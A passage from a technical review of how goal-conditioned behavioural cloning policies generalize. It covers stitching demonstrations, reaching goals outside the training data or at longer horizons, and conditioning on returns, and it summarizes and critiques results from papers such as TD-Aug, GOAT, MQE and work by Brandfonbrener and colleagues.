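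Mandlekar and colleagues avoided the need for a distance measure by having the robot perform the missing trajectories. A generative model produced an image of what might happen next, and a low-level policy tried to bring it about. Once the bread was in the bowl, the generated images sometimes led the robot to the oven and sometimes to the plate, regardless of where the bread had started. The researchers collected 50 successful attempts from each starting arrangement this way, then trained an ordinary GCBC policy on them. The new policy succeeded on 80% of attempts to take bread from the table to the plate and 50% from the container to the oven, while the original clone had scored zero on both. This method takes extra time on the real robot and requires a first policy good enough to finish the task by chance.

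*NEEDLEWORK* (2026) joins demonstrations without running the robot. One network takes camera observations from two points in the recordings and generates a sequence of actions to get from the first to the second. Another predicts whether those actions would reach the second point and how many steps they would take. The program can therefore avoid joining situations that look alike but have no short route between them.

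### Learning which states are close in time

Another approach keeps the training goals the same but changes how the network represents them. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder, a network that turns each state and goal into a list of numbers before the policy receives it. Suppose the encoder gives states 3 and 4 in the small example similar numbers, because one soon follows the other. In state 2, the policy will then treat goal 4 much like goal 3 and go up.

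Their method, BYOL-γ, encourages such encodings by adding a second loss to the usual cloning loss. The program picks a state and, at a random delay, a later state from the same trajectory, then trains a predictor to output the later state's encoding from the earlier one's. No training example needs to connect state 2 with state 4 directly, because the encoder learns from one trajectory that 2 is close to 3 and from the other that 3 is close to 4.

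The researchers tested this on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated tasks. Its "stitch" datasets contain trajectories that cross at most four cells of a maze, while the test tasks involve longer trips. Averaged over eight datasets, most of them of this type, success rose from 26% for GCBC to 35% with BYOL-γ. A version that predicted only the next state did no better than GCBC on average. The gain was mostly in tasks where the policy received the state as numbers, where success rose from 21% to 33%. With images, it rose only from 34% to 37%.

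Some of this improvement may come from tuning. For each dataset, the researchers tried four weights for the extra loss and reported the best result, while plain GCBC has no such weight. Success also fell as goals got further away. In the largest maze, no method reached the furthest goals, which required joining about eight trajectories.

### Telling the policy how likely it is to succeed

*Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang et al., 2025) gives the policy a third input alongside the state and the goal. This input, Q, is an estimate of how likely the agent is to reach the goal after a particular action. During training, each example includes the Q of the action the demonstrator took. When the agent is running, the program predicts the highest Q available in the current state and passes it to the policy, which chooses an action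 to match.

To predict the highest value instead of the average, the program uses a squared error that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. This pushes the estimate towards the value of the best action in the data. The prediction does not exceed that action's Q, so the policy is not conditioned on a higher chance of success than the data supports.

The paper illustrates the idea with two crossing trajectories, much like the five-state example. Going up from the start leads to the crossing and has a Q of one half, because an agent that switched between demonstrators would reach the goal half the time. Going right has a Q of zero. A policy given one half as its third input therefore goes up.

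The recordings alone don't give the value of one half. The program estimates Q from states and goals in the same trajectory, and no trajectory in the example goes from that start to that goal, so an estimate that matched the recordings exactly would be zero for both actions. The method works only if the network that estimates Q already generalises across trajectories, so the method moves part of the problem from the policy to the estimate.

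In practice, the new method from Lei and colleagues often generalises. It improved both Decision Transformer and RvS in every ball and ant maze from Ghugare and colleagues, and did better than temporal goal augmentation. Lei and colleagues also found that policies trained with augmentation often produced paths that crossed walls, which they attribute to unsuitable training goals.

On six of the older D4RL ant-maze datasets, a version that uses returns instead of goals scored a total of 316.4 out of 600. Decision Transformer scored 126.3, and implicit Q-learning, which uses TD learning, scored 432.0. These totals are weaker evidence about stitching because Ghugare and colleagues found overlap between training and test pairs in D4RL.

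*QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, shows why a return is a poor substitute for Q here. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, every state in a failed trajectory has a return of zero, even if the agent was on the right path for most of it. In one ant-maze dataset, returns helped distinguish good from bad choices for only 25% of the recorded states and actions, compared with 92% for Q.

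### Imagining goals that no trajectory reached

The largest reported gains come from TD-Aug, which Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*. Like temporal goal augmentation, TD-Aug trains the cloned policy on demonstrated actions paired with new goals. It gets those goals from a generative model of future states, while temporal goal augmentation gets them from groups of nearby states.

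The model takes a state and an action and outputs a state that the agent might be in some time later. TD learning trains it to satisfy

M(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(· | s, a) + γ E[M(· | s′, a′)]

M(· | s, a) is the distribution of future states after taking action a in state s, and P(· | s, a) is the distribution of the next state. The last term averages the model's own output over the next state s′ and action a′. With probability 1 − γ, the sampled future state is the next state. Otherwise, it comes from the model's prediction at the next state.

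In the five-state example, going up from state 2 leads to state 3. The model has learned from both demonstrators that state 3 can lead to either 4 or 5. Its predictions for state 2 therefore include state 4, and the program can create the missing example without a distance measure. Because the prediction for each state builds on the prediction for the next, the model can in principle join any number of trajectories.

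Predictions built on other predictions become unreliable over long periods. TD-Aug reduces this problem by using real future states from the demonstration for the first part of the trajectory and the model's predictions only after that. The cloned policy then trains on an equal mixture of real and predicted goals.

The researchers tested it on OGBench tasks that require stitching:

| Task | Clone alone | Clone with TD-Aug |
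|---|---|---|
| Ball, medium maze | 55% | 99% |
| Ball, large maze | 26% | 97% |
| Ball, giant maze | 0% | 54% |
| Ball, maze with teleporters | 44% | 66% |
| **Average, ball mazes** | **31%** | **79%** |
| Ant seen in images, medium maze | 45% | 84% |
| Ant seen in images, large maze | 12% | 28% |
| **Average, image mazes** | **29%** | **56%** |
| **Average, moving blocks and pressing buttons** | **13%** | **52%** |

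For the manipulation tasks, the researchers made new datasets in which each trajectory contained a single action, such as moving one block or pressing one button. The tests required several actions in a row.

Comparisons on the ball mazes suggest that most of the gain comes from joining trajectories. Temporal goal augmentation averaged 50%. A version of the new method whose model learned only from what followed in the same trajectory averaged 37%, little better than the clone alone. That version also supplied many imagined goals, but none crossed from one trajectory to another.

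The gain on images is smaller than it looks, because the clone that scored 29% used a separately trained image encoder, which TD-Aug needs. An ordinary GCBC policy without that encoder scored 45% on the same two mazes, so the gain over the simplest alternative is 11 percentage points. All of these experiments were in simulation, and Lawson and colleagues say that scaling the model up to real robots, with their cameras and partial views, is an open problem.

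TD-Aug also leaves one weakness of cloning in place. If all the training goals came from a perfect model, the ideal clone would be

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) p_β(g | s, a) / p_β(g | s)

This is the earlier formula, except that the probabilities now include routes that switch between demonstrators. Lawson and colleagues prove that training this way amounts to a single step of improvement over the behaviour prior. The policy is now defined for goals that only a joined route can reach, but it still favours common actions, as when the arm pushed a block left because most demonstrators had.

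### Whether larger networks can stitch on their own

These remedies all assume that a network needs help to stitch. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) questions this, pointing out that outside small examples, trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state. In the kitchen experiment, for example, the bread would almost never lie in the bowl at the same angle twice. Even TD learning can connect two such recordings only if the network treats similar states alike, and a network that does this well could perhaps stitch without TD learning.

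Stitching combines trajectories to get from a start to a goal, and it can be exact or generalised. In exact stitching, one trajectory goes from the start to a waypoint, and another goes from that same waypoint to the goal. In generalised stitching, no trajectories in the data share a waypoint that would connect the start to the goal. One trajectory goes from the start to a waypoint, another goes from a different waypoint to the goal, and the network has to generalise between the two waypoints.

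To test both, the researchers built a grid world in which an agent picks up boxes and carries them to target positions. The agents chose actions using learned value estimates. Some learned these estimates with TD learning, and others with Monte Carlo methods, which learn from what happened later in each trajectory.

The test of exact stitching used a six-by-six board divided into quarters. In training, the agent moved boxes from one quarter to a neighbouring one. In the test, it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by combining two moves it had practised. With one box, a TD method called DQN was almost perfect, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. But DQN got worse as the number of boxes increased, and it never succeeded with four. Sometimes the agent carried one box to the final quarter while others were still on the way, which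 created an arrangement that had never occurred in training.

For generalised stitching, training episodes on a five-by-five board began with some boxes already on their targets, and test episodes began with none on theirs. The Monte Carlo methods did well, including contrastive RL, which still performed well when it had to move four boxes after training with only three left to move. In an experiment with three boxes, one already in place during training, most agents did nearly as well in the test as in training, with or without TD learning.

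Bortkiewicz and colleagues repeated that experiment with larger value networks, which had eight hidden layers of 1,024 units instead of two layers of 256. The difference between training and test performance shrank for both TD and Monte Carlo methods. They conclude that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between the two methods.

They tested network size only on the task with boxes already in place, which may be the easier of the two to generalise. An agent that had learned to carry any misplaced box to an empty target could use the same behaviour for two boxes or three. The test states also all lay within the range of the training states. The experiments do not show whether a larger network would have prevented the failures on the divided board.

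The results also transfer poorly to cloning. The agents collected 500 million transitions while they learned, so they could try their current behaviour and learn from what happened, whereas a clone has only a fixed set of demonstrations. Unlike GCBC, the value methods also trained on states paired with randomly chosen goals, including goals from other trajectories. The researchers did not train a separate policy, so they did not test whether one would generalise the same way.

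Scale seems to help less when the dataset is fixed. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports that many standard value-based methods hardly improved on long, complex tasks, even with around a billion examples, and that larger networks did not solve the problem. The paper attributes this to errors in TD learning that build up over many steps, and finds that methods that shorten the horizon do benefit from more data. This obstacle differs from the one in the five-state example because TD learning can join the trajectories, but may do so too inaccurately to be useful over long distances.

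Ghugare and colleagues ran the main direct test of scale for clones, but their networks were small by current standards. A much larger clone might extend its patterns to new pairs of start and goal more often, but neither the lemma nor these experiments show how often. Changing what the recordings contain has had a clearer effect. In the block and button tasks, the clone scored 13% after training on single actions and 44% after training on longer recordings, in which one action followed another.

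## When the goal lies beyond the places or distances demonstrated

Stitching cannot help with a goal that no recording passes through, such as the far corner of the table. The policy has to extrapolate beyond its data. A goal much further away than any in training poses a related problem.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an agent stands at position s on a line, and each action moves it one step to the left (−1) or to the right (+1). In every demonstration, the goal g is somewhere to the right, and the demonstrator walks right until reaching it. Two rules fit these data perfectly:

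- Always move right: a = +1.
- Move towards the goal: a = +1 if g > s, and a = −1 if g < s.

Both rules match every recorded action, so both have the lowest possible loss. They disagree on every goal to the left, so one demonstration with a goal there would distinguish them. Even a million more demonstrations with goals to the right would not.

Research on how networks extrapolate gives some reason to expect the wrong rule. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, which tends to be close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. Here that guess is "right", because every recorded action is a move to the right.

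Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied simple networks with ReLU units, a common type whose output is flat on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. A short distance outside the range of the training data, the networks' predictions became almost exactly linear, so they could continue a straight-line trend but failed on squares, square roots and cosines.

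A policy can extrapolate badly even when the correct rule is linear. Suppose the agent can take steps of any size and the demonstrator covers the whole distance in one move, so that a = g − s. Xu and colleagues prove that an extremely wide two-layer network learns a linear rule everywhere if its training data cover every direction from the origin. With the single input g − s, two examples are enough, one on each side of zero. In their experiments, networks extrapolated badly when some training inputs were restricted to positive values. Demonstrations whose goals are all to the agent's right have the same gap, because g − s is never negative.

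### Goals on the other half of a circle

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, built a two-dimensional version of this problem. The agent is a point on a plane, and the policy receives the coordinates of the agent and the goal. At each step, the ideal policy moves the agent by the difference between the two, up to one unit along each axis. A network that learned this rule could reach any goal on the plane.

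The training trajectories and goals lay mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lay all the way around that circle and around a larger one of radius 20. One dataset contained ten clean expert trajectories, and the others contained 10 and 50 noisy ones. Each cell below gives the success rate on the smaller circle, then on the larger one:

| Method | 10 clean | 10 noisy | 50 noisy |
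|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 67%, 45% | 29%, 6% | 57%, 10% |
| Cloning with relabelled goals | 72%, 3% | 66%, 12% | 98%, 33% |
| Pessimistic value method | 39%, 1% | 52%, 16% | 84%, 75% |
| WGCSL (weighted cloning) | 82%, 40% | 94%, 53% | 96%, 81% |
| GOAT (weighted cloning) | 86%, 48% | 94%, 69% | 100%, 92% |

The figures are more modest than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that plain cloning generalises well from clean data. A policy that reached every goal on the upper half of the smaller circle and none on the lower half would score about 50%. The clone scored 67%, so if it reached all the upper goals, it reached only about a third of the lower ones. Its 45% on the larger circle is better evidence of generalisation, because every goal there is further out than the training goals.

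Trained on ten noisy trajectories, plain cloning almost stopped working on the larger circle. The researchers attribute this to the network fitting the noise. When a demonstrator wanders on the way to a goal, "move towards the goal" no longer matches the recorded actions exactly, and a more complicated pattern can fit them better.

The pessimistic method, conservative Q-learning, chooses actions using a value function. Such methods can badly overestimate the value of actions that are missing from the data, because no recorded outcome corrects the estimate. In this experiment, a similar method without pessimism never reached a test goal after training on ten trajectories, clean or noisy. Conservative Q-learning counters the overestimation by lowering its estimates for missing actions. With clean data, this kept the agent on the upper half of the plane even when the goal was on the lower half.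 None of the five strengths of pessimism tested raised the success rate on the larger circle above 9%. The method did much better with 50 noisy trajectories, which covered more of the plane.

### Weighting the examples

WGCSL, short for weighted goal-conditioned supervised learning, is an earlier method, and GOAT is the one that Yang and colleagues propose. Both clone actions from relabelled trajectories, but they multiply each example's term in the loss by a weight:

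L(π) = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ, gᵢ)

GOAT's weight is the product of three numbers. The first is e²ᴬ, capped at 10, where A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the recorded action is for this goal than what the policy would do. The estimate comes from value functions trained by TD learning. An action with an advantage of 0.5 counts 2.7 times as much as one with an advantage of zero. In the earlier example of pushing a block past a post, this would raise the share of pushes to the right, which were rarer but worked more often.

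The second number removes most of the influence of poor examples. It is 1 if an example's advantage is above a threshold and 0.05 if it is below. The threshold rises during training until, on most tasks, only the best fifth of examples keep their full weight. This weighting also helps when demonstrators took different routes to the same goal, because a policy that averages two good actions may produce a bad one.

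The third number, which ranges from 0.5 to 1, is larger for combinations of state and goal that are rare in the data. Counting these combinations is difficult when states are continuous, so GOAT trains five value networks from different random starting points and measures how much their estimates differ. The estimates tend to differ more where there was less training data. In practice, this number gave more weight to examples that the policy predicted poorly and to those with distant goals.

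WGCSL uses the first two numbers but not the third. These numbers change which recorded actions the network fits most closely, and therefore which pattern it extends to new goals, but none of them creates an example for a missing goal.

### Tests with a simulated robot

The same researchers then tested the methods on 26 tasks with a simulated robot arm or hand, 17 of which had starts or goals outside the training region. In the task called Reach Left-Right, the arm had to move its gripper to a given point. The training data consisted of 200 trajectories of 50 steps each, all of which stayed on the right. The table gives success rates for this and three other tasks, first for familiar goals and then for new ones:

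| Task | Familiar and new goals | Plain cloning | WGCSL | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | right, left | 92.0%, 30.4% | 100%, 97.8% | 100%, 99.0% |
| Reach | near, far | 85.3%, 37.9% | 100%, 89.0% | 100%, 97.6% |
| Pick up | low, high | 72.4%, 3.0% | 98.6%, 66.6% | 99.8%, 71.9% |
| Slide | near, far | 26.6%, 0.0% | 73.1%, 17.4% | 76.9%, 29.0% |
| **Average, all 26 tasks** | | **59.5%, 21.7%** | **88.1%, 62.1%** | **90.3%, 67.9%** |

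The near-perfect results for reaching to the left are consistent with the one-dimensional example because the training data had a smaller gap. A trained agent collected the data with added noise, including random actions 30% of the time, so the gripper would sometimes have moved left while staying in the right half of its workspace. Relabelling turns some of those movements into examples of reaching a goal to the left of the gripper, so the direction was familiar even though the places on the left were new. Even with relabelling, ordinary cloning reached only 36.3% of the new goals.

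Sliding an object to a distant goal was much more difficult. GOAT succeeded on 29% of attempts and plain cloning on none. The arm cannot correct the object's path after hitting it, so a more distant goal probably needs a harder hit than those in the data.

Yang and colleagues added GOAT's parts one at a time and measured the average success on new goals. Relabelling raised it from 21.7% to 28.8%, and weighting by advantage raised it to 53.1%. The threshold and several value networks together raised it to 63.4%, and the weight for rare combinations raised it to 67.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating better actions. The last gain is less certain, because they chose the strength of that weight separately for each group of tasks and found that the best setting varied.

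Pessimism hurt performance less here than on the plane. Conservative Q-learning reached 94.5% of the new goals on the left, but it averaged only 46.5% across all 17 tasks with new starts or goals.

Another experiment shows that success on familiar goals is a poor predictor of success on new ones. The researchers changed GOAT's value networks to estimate the value of a state instead of the value of an action in that state. Success on familiar goals fell only from 90.3% to 87.8%, but success on new goals fell from 67.9% to 51.4%. Success at lifting an object to a high position fell from 71.9% to 17.5%.

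### What the error bound guarantees

Yang and colleagues derived GOAT from a mathematical bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than an expert when the test goals differ from the training goals. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss of reward ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² × [E₁ + E₂ + D + √((log 2|Π| + log 1/δ) / 2m)]

The left side is the expert's expected total reward minus the policy's, averaged over the test pairs of start and goal. R is the largest reward possible in one step. The discount γ is slightly below 1 and reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. The terms in the brackets are as follows:

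- E₁ is the measured difference between the policy's actions and those it imitates, which are the weighted actions in the data.
- E₂ is the difference between those weighted actions and what a true expert would do. Weighting by advantage aims to reduce it.
- D is the distribution shift, the difference between the training pairs and the test pairs.
- The square root covers the error from having only m training examples. |Π| is the number of policies the training procedure could choose from, which the theorem assumes is finite.

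D is twice the difference between the training and test probabilities of the set of pairs for which that difference is largest. If training and test pairs do not overlap, the set of all test pairs has probability 1 in testing and 0 in training, so D is 2, its largest possible value.

In the robot experiments, γ was 0.98 and the largest reward was 1. The factor in front of the brackets is then 2 / 0.02² = 5,000, and with D equal to 2 the bound exceeds 10,000. But a policy that received the full reward at every step forever would collect only 1 / 0.02 = 50, so no policy can lose more than 50 compared with the expert. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for goals outside the training region.

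The bound is also uninformative in much milder cases. It falls below 50 only if D is below 0.01, which means that the probability of every set of pairs must differ by less than half a percentage point between training and testing.

The one-dimensional example shows why a bound of this kind cannot determine whether a policy will reach goals outside the training range. If the expert moves towards the goal and every training goal is to the right, E₁ and E₂ are zero for both rules. The other two terms do not depend on the rule, so "always move right" and "move towards the goal" have the same bound, even though only the second reaches goals to the left.

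A second theorem in the paper supports the weight for rare pairs. If nothing is known about the test except that it cannot concentrate too heavily on a few pairs, spreading the training weight evenly over all pairs gives the smallest worst-case value of D. But the improvement can be tiny. If the test might concentrate on any 1% of the pairs, the worst-case D is still 1.98 out of a maximum of 2. Weighting also cannot produce an even spread when some pairs have no training examples, because there is nothing to weight. The evidence for GOAT is therefore its experimental results.

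### From near goals to distant ones

A policy can also fail when the goal is in a place the training data cover but is farther away than the goals it was trained on. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that including more distant goals in training makes cloned policies worse at reaching nearby ones. Ideally, a policy trained on nearby goals could reach distant ones without further training. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this horizon generalisation. In their strict definition, a policy has it if acting optimally for every pair of start and goal closer than some distance c implies acting optimally for every pair, however far apart.

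They connect it to a second property, planning invariance. Suppose a planner picks a waypoint w on the way from state s to goal g. A policy is planning-invariant if it takes the same action whether it receives the waypoint or the final goal:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

Giving such a policy a series of waypoints would not help it, because it already behaves as if it had them.

Ordinary cloning does not ensure this, because its loss does not tie the action for the distant goal to the action for the waypoint. Myers and colleagues prove that a policy without planning invariance can be perfect for all goals up to some number of steps away and wrong for a goal one step further. They construct such a policy by taking a perfect one and changing its action for that one goal.

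One way to get planning invariance is to choose actions using a distance d(s, g), which estimates how long it takes to get from s to g. The distance must obey the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

In other words, going directly never takes longer than going through w. The distance can differ between the two directions. For example, knocking over a stack of blocks takes a moment, while rebuilding it takes much longer. Mathematicians call this kind of distance a quasimetric.

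Suppose an agent always acts optimally for goals up to 10 steps away, and a user requests one that is 20 steps away. A waypoint halfway along the shortest route is 10 steps from both the agent and the goal. The agent's best action for reaching the waypoint leaves it 9 steps from the waypoint and so, by the triangle inequality, at most 9 + 10 = 19 steps from the goal. One step cannot bring the agent closer to the goal than that, so the action is also optimal for the goal. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent can reach any goal up to 20 steps away. Repeating the argument extends this to 40 steps, then 80, and so on.

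This proof holds only if the agent succeeds at nearby goals everywhere, including all along the route. It covers new pairs of familiar states but not unseen states, such as a corner of the table that never appears in the data. Planning invariance alone is also not enough. The rule "always move right" is planning-invariant because it ignores the goal, but it never reaches a goal to the left.

The distance also has to be accurate. The triangle inequality prevents a learned distance from exceeding the sum of its parts, but not from being too small. A network could assign a short distance between the agent and a point behind a wall without violating the inequality. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) raises a similar objection, that the inequality relates the costs of reaching different states but does not specify which moves are possible or which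 paths are blocked.

### Tests at increasing distances

Myers and colleagues first tested the idea in a small maze, using 3,000 random trajectories of 50 steps. These connected only 14% of the possible pairs of start and goal. The researchers estimated distances from the average travel times in the data and had an agent favour actions that reduced the distance to the goal. They then corrected the distances and repeated the test. Whenever a route through a third point was shorter than the estimated distance between two others, they replaced the estimate with the length of that route, until no estimates changed. With the corrected distances, the agent did almost as well on distant goals as on near ones. This is expected because the correction closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths.

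Neural networks trained in the same maze did less well. The comparison used η, the fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps when the goal is twice as far away. CMD-1, a network built to obey the triangle inequality, had an η of about 0.8. Networks that used straight-line distance between learned representations had an η of about 0.5. This distance also obeys the triangle inequality, but it cannot represent a trip that takes longer in one direction than in the other. An unrestricted network did worse than either.

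If a policy always reaches goals 10 steps away, an η of 0.8 means that it would reach about half of the goals 80 steps away, which is three doublings of the distance. With an η of 0.5, it would reach an eighth of them. Myers and colleagues describe 0.5 as a critical point, above which the policy's total "reach" is infinite, because each doubling adds a band of distances twice as wide as the previous one, which makes up for the falling success rate. Even a policy with infinite reach may be unlikely to reach any particular distant goal.

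The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged ant on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods still succeeded part of the time, but none generalised perfectly. In a winding ant maze and with a simulated humanoid, CMD-1 again had a higher η than a standard network. All these agents chose actions using learned distances or values, not behavioural cloning.

In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested much longer distances with fixed datasets. Their method, MQE, also uses a network whose distances satisfy the triangle inequality. It learns from waypoints in the recordings by making the distance from a state to a goal match the distance from a later state to that goal, plus a fixed amount for each step between the two states. The policy then learns to reduce the distance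 while staying close to the recorded actions.

In one test, the training trajectories in an ant maze were only 4 metres long, while crossing the largest maze took up to 4,000 steps. MQE succeeded on 27.6% of attempts, and none of the seven other methods exceeded 0.5%. Three of those methods, like MQE, used networks that obeyed the triangle inequality, but two scored zero and the third scored 0.2%, so the inequality alone was not enough. How the distance was trained also mattered. In a humanoid maze, MQE's success rate fell from 26.5% to zero when it always used the next state as the waypoint.

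*Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) adds that MQE makes stronger assumptions about the problem's structure than ordinary TD learning does, and can be sensitive to errors in them. On most of the tasks that involved moving objects using camera images, a method that sets intermediate goals did better than MQE.

Zheng and colleagues also used a real robot arm. In the training data, each demonstration moved a single object. In the tests, the robot received one image of the finished scene, with up to four objects moved, and had 15 attempts at each task. The comparison included GCBC and implicit Q-learning, which uses TD learning without a special distance:

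| Objects to move | GCBC | Implicit Q-learning | MQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| 2 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| 3 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| 4 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The clone's decline is weak evidence that distant goals are especially difficult. The clone moved a single object only a third of the time. If it had the same one-in-three chance with each further object, the expected number of successes would be 1.7 with two objects and 0.6 with three, which is close to what happened. Even MQE, the best method, declined more than repeated chances of failure would explain. The same calculation predicts about eight successes with three objects and six with four, but MQE achieved four and two.

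A drawer-opening task gives clearer evidence about the clone, which opened the drawer on 10 of 15 attempts but failed all 15 when the goal image showed an open drawer with an object inside. MQE succeeded on 12 attempts with the first goal and 5 with the second.

### Changing the coordinates

A simpler approach is to describe the problem so that a new situation looks like an old one. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the demonstrations start between positions 0 and 10, with goals up to five steps to the right. A start at 100 and a goal at 103 are both far outside the training data if the network receives s and g separately, but if it receives only the difference, g − s, the input is 3, which is within the training range.

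Doshi, Bagatella and Coros (2024) apply this idea to robot arms in *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning*. Their first transformation measures the positions of all objects, and the arm's movements, from the gripper instead of from a fixed point such as the robot's base. It assumes that how to grasp a block depends on where the block is relative to the gripper, not on where both are in the room.

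The second transformation also limits distances. If an object is further from the gripper than a chosen radius λ, the program moves its recorded position to the point at distance λ in the same direction:

x → λx / ‖x‖ if ‖x‖ ≥ λ

Here x is the object's position relative to the gripper and ‖x‖ is the distance between them. With λ set to 10 centimetres, the policy receives the same input for blocks 30 and 90 centimetres away in the same direction. This assumes that the exact distance matters only once the gripper is close to the object.

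This replaces a distant goal with a nearby one in the same direction, much like giving the policy a waypoint. But the waypoint lies on a straight line to the goal, so it would be a poor guide in a maze. The two transformations deal with unfamiliar places and distances, but not unfamiliar directions. If every training goal is to the right, g − s is always positive in the data, so a goal to the left, where g − s is negative, is still new.

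Doshi and colleagues tested unfamiliar starting positions for objects, with the target kept fixed. In two simulated tasks, an arm had to move a block or fit a tool over a peg. In a third, a point had to push a T-shaped object to the centre of a plane. The second transformation performed at least as well as the original coordinates in every case, and sometimes much better. It succeeded most clearly in the pushing task, where the demonstrations started with the object up to 180 pixels from the centre, and a diffusion policy using the transformation did well from most starting points up to 534 pixels away. The first transformation alone helped only in some cases.

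If λ is too small, the policy loses information it needs for the task and performs worse even at familiar positions. If λ is too large, the transformation rarely changes anything.

The gains were small on a real arm. Over 15 attempts from unfamiliar positions, the policy with the original coordinates moved the object an average of 16% of the way to the target. The average was 12% with the first transformation and 21% with the second. The object ended an average of 19.8 centimetres from the target with the original coordinates and 18.5 centimetres with the second transformation. The researchers trained only one policy of each kind for this test, so a difference of about a centimetre could easily be due to chance.

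The method also needs each object's position as numbers, which the real robot got from printed markers on the object. It cannot directly transform camera images, which most general-purpose robot policies take as input.

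## When the requested outcome is better or rarer than those recorded

Upside-down reinforcement learning, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2019, and the Decision Transformer use a desired score, called the return, as the goal. The Bayes formula for the ideal clone still applies, but it again gives 0/0 if no recording earned the requested return.

### The argument for just asking

Reinforcement learning usually needs many trials. Jang (2021), in *Just Ask for Generalization*, notes that measuring a robot's success rate on one task to within a couple of percentage points can take thousands of attempts, and a general-purpose robot might have millions of tasks. TD learning can use old recordings instead of new trials, but it is often unstable with large networks. Supervised learning learns from large, varied datasets more reliably. Jang therefore suggests training one network on behaviour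 of every quality, labelled by how good it is, and then asking the network for the best behaviour.

Jang gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Its developers found that imitating players of all levels, with each player's skill as an input, worked better than imitating experts alone. But the dataset included expert games, so a request for expert play was not new. An image generator that drew a baby panda with headphones looking into a mirror is closer to an example of meeting a new request, since Jang thinks its training data contained no such picture.

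Conditioning on an outcome gives the behaviour that usually accompanied it in the data, which may not be the behaviour most likely to bring it about. That is why the ideal clone kept pushing the block left even though pushing right worked four times as often. A high score can also come from luck, and copying a lucky demonstrator's actions does not reliably produce the same score.

### Luck and coverage

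Suppose one action always gives 0.9 points, while another gives 1 point a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Demonstrators choose each equally often. If a user requests 1 point, a policy that perfectly imitates the demonstrations that scored 1 will always choose the second action, since no other action gave that score, and will average 0.1 points. Requesting 0.9 points would solve the problem in this example. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a general form of the example.

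In another of their examples, no requested score makes the policy reliably choose the better action. Each of the two actions earns either 1 point or nothing. The better action earns the point 90% of the time, but the demonstrators chose it only 10% of the time. The worse one earns it 10% of the time, and they chose it 90% of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half of the successful recordings. A policy asked for 1 point chooses each action equally often and averages 0.5 points, and asking for 0 lowers the average further. Always choosing the better action would average 0.9.

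Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning works under three conditions:

- From every starting state, at least a fraction α of trajectories in the data earn the requested return.
- At every step, the chance that an action has anything other than its usual result is at most ε.
- The request stays consistent, which means that it falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

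If a task has H steps and each pays between 0 and 1, the policy's average return then falls short of the request by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

For example, in a ten-step task where actions misfire once in 10,000 times, the shortfall is at most 0.04 points if half of the trajectories reach the requested return, and at most about 1 point if 1% do. If only 0.1% do, the bound is slightly above 10 points, which is more than the task's maximum return, so it guarantees nothing.

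If actions always have their usual effect, ε is zero and so is the shortfall, however rare the requested return is. But this assumes unlimited data. A second theorem, for a limited number of trajectories N, gives an error bound that grows in proportion to 1/α and shrinks only with the fourth root of N. Halving the coverage α therefore takes 16 times as many trajectories to keep the same bound. Fewer may be enough to keep the same error, since Brandfonbrener and colleagues do not know whether the fourth root is the best possible rate. Neither theorem applies if the coverage is zero.

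Results can differ from requests even when the data cover the request. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the Decision Transformer that takes two requests, one for reward and one for a limit on safety costs. Depending on the task, the trained policies exceeded the cost limit, stayed far below it, or did each at different settings. Under assumptions that include near-determinism and coverage of the request, the researchers prove that the gap between request and result changes smoothly with the request. Their method therefore adjusts both requests cautiously while the policy is running.

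### Ten choices in a row

Suppose a task consists of ten choices between two options. Each correct choice earns a point, and the demonstrators choose at random. A perfect trajectory occurs on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tries, so the chance that 500 demonstrations include no perfect one is (1023/1024)⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Yet each of the ten correct choices appears in about 250 demonstrations, followed immediately by a point. A method that learns from single steps, such as TD learning, therefore has enough information to learn all ten correct choices.

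A policy that learns from total scores has less information to learn from. On average, about 123 of the 500 demonstrations score 5, about 22 score 8, and only about five score 9. The probability that the ideal clone makes the first choice correctly is the requested score divided by ten, so it is 50% for a request of 5 and 90% for a request of 9. If a network extended this linear relationship to a request for 10, it would choose correctly every time and achieve the requested score.

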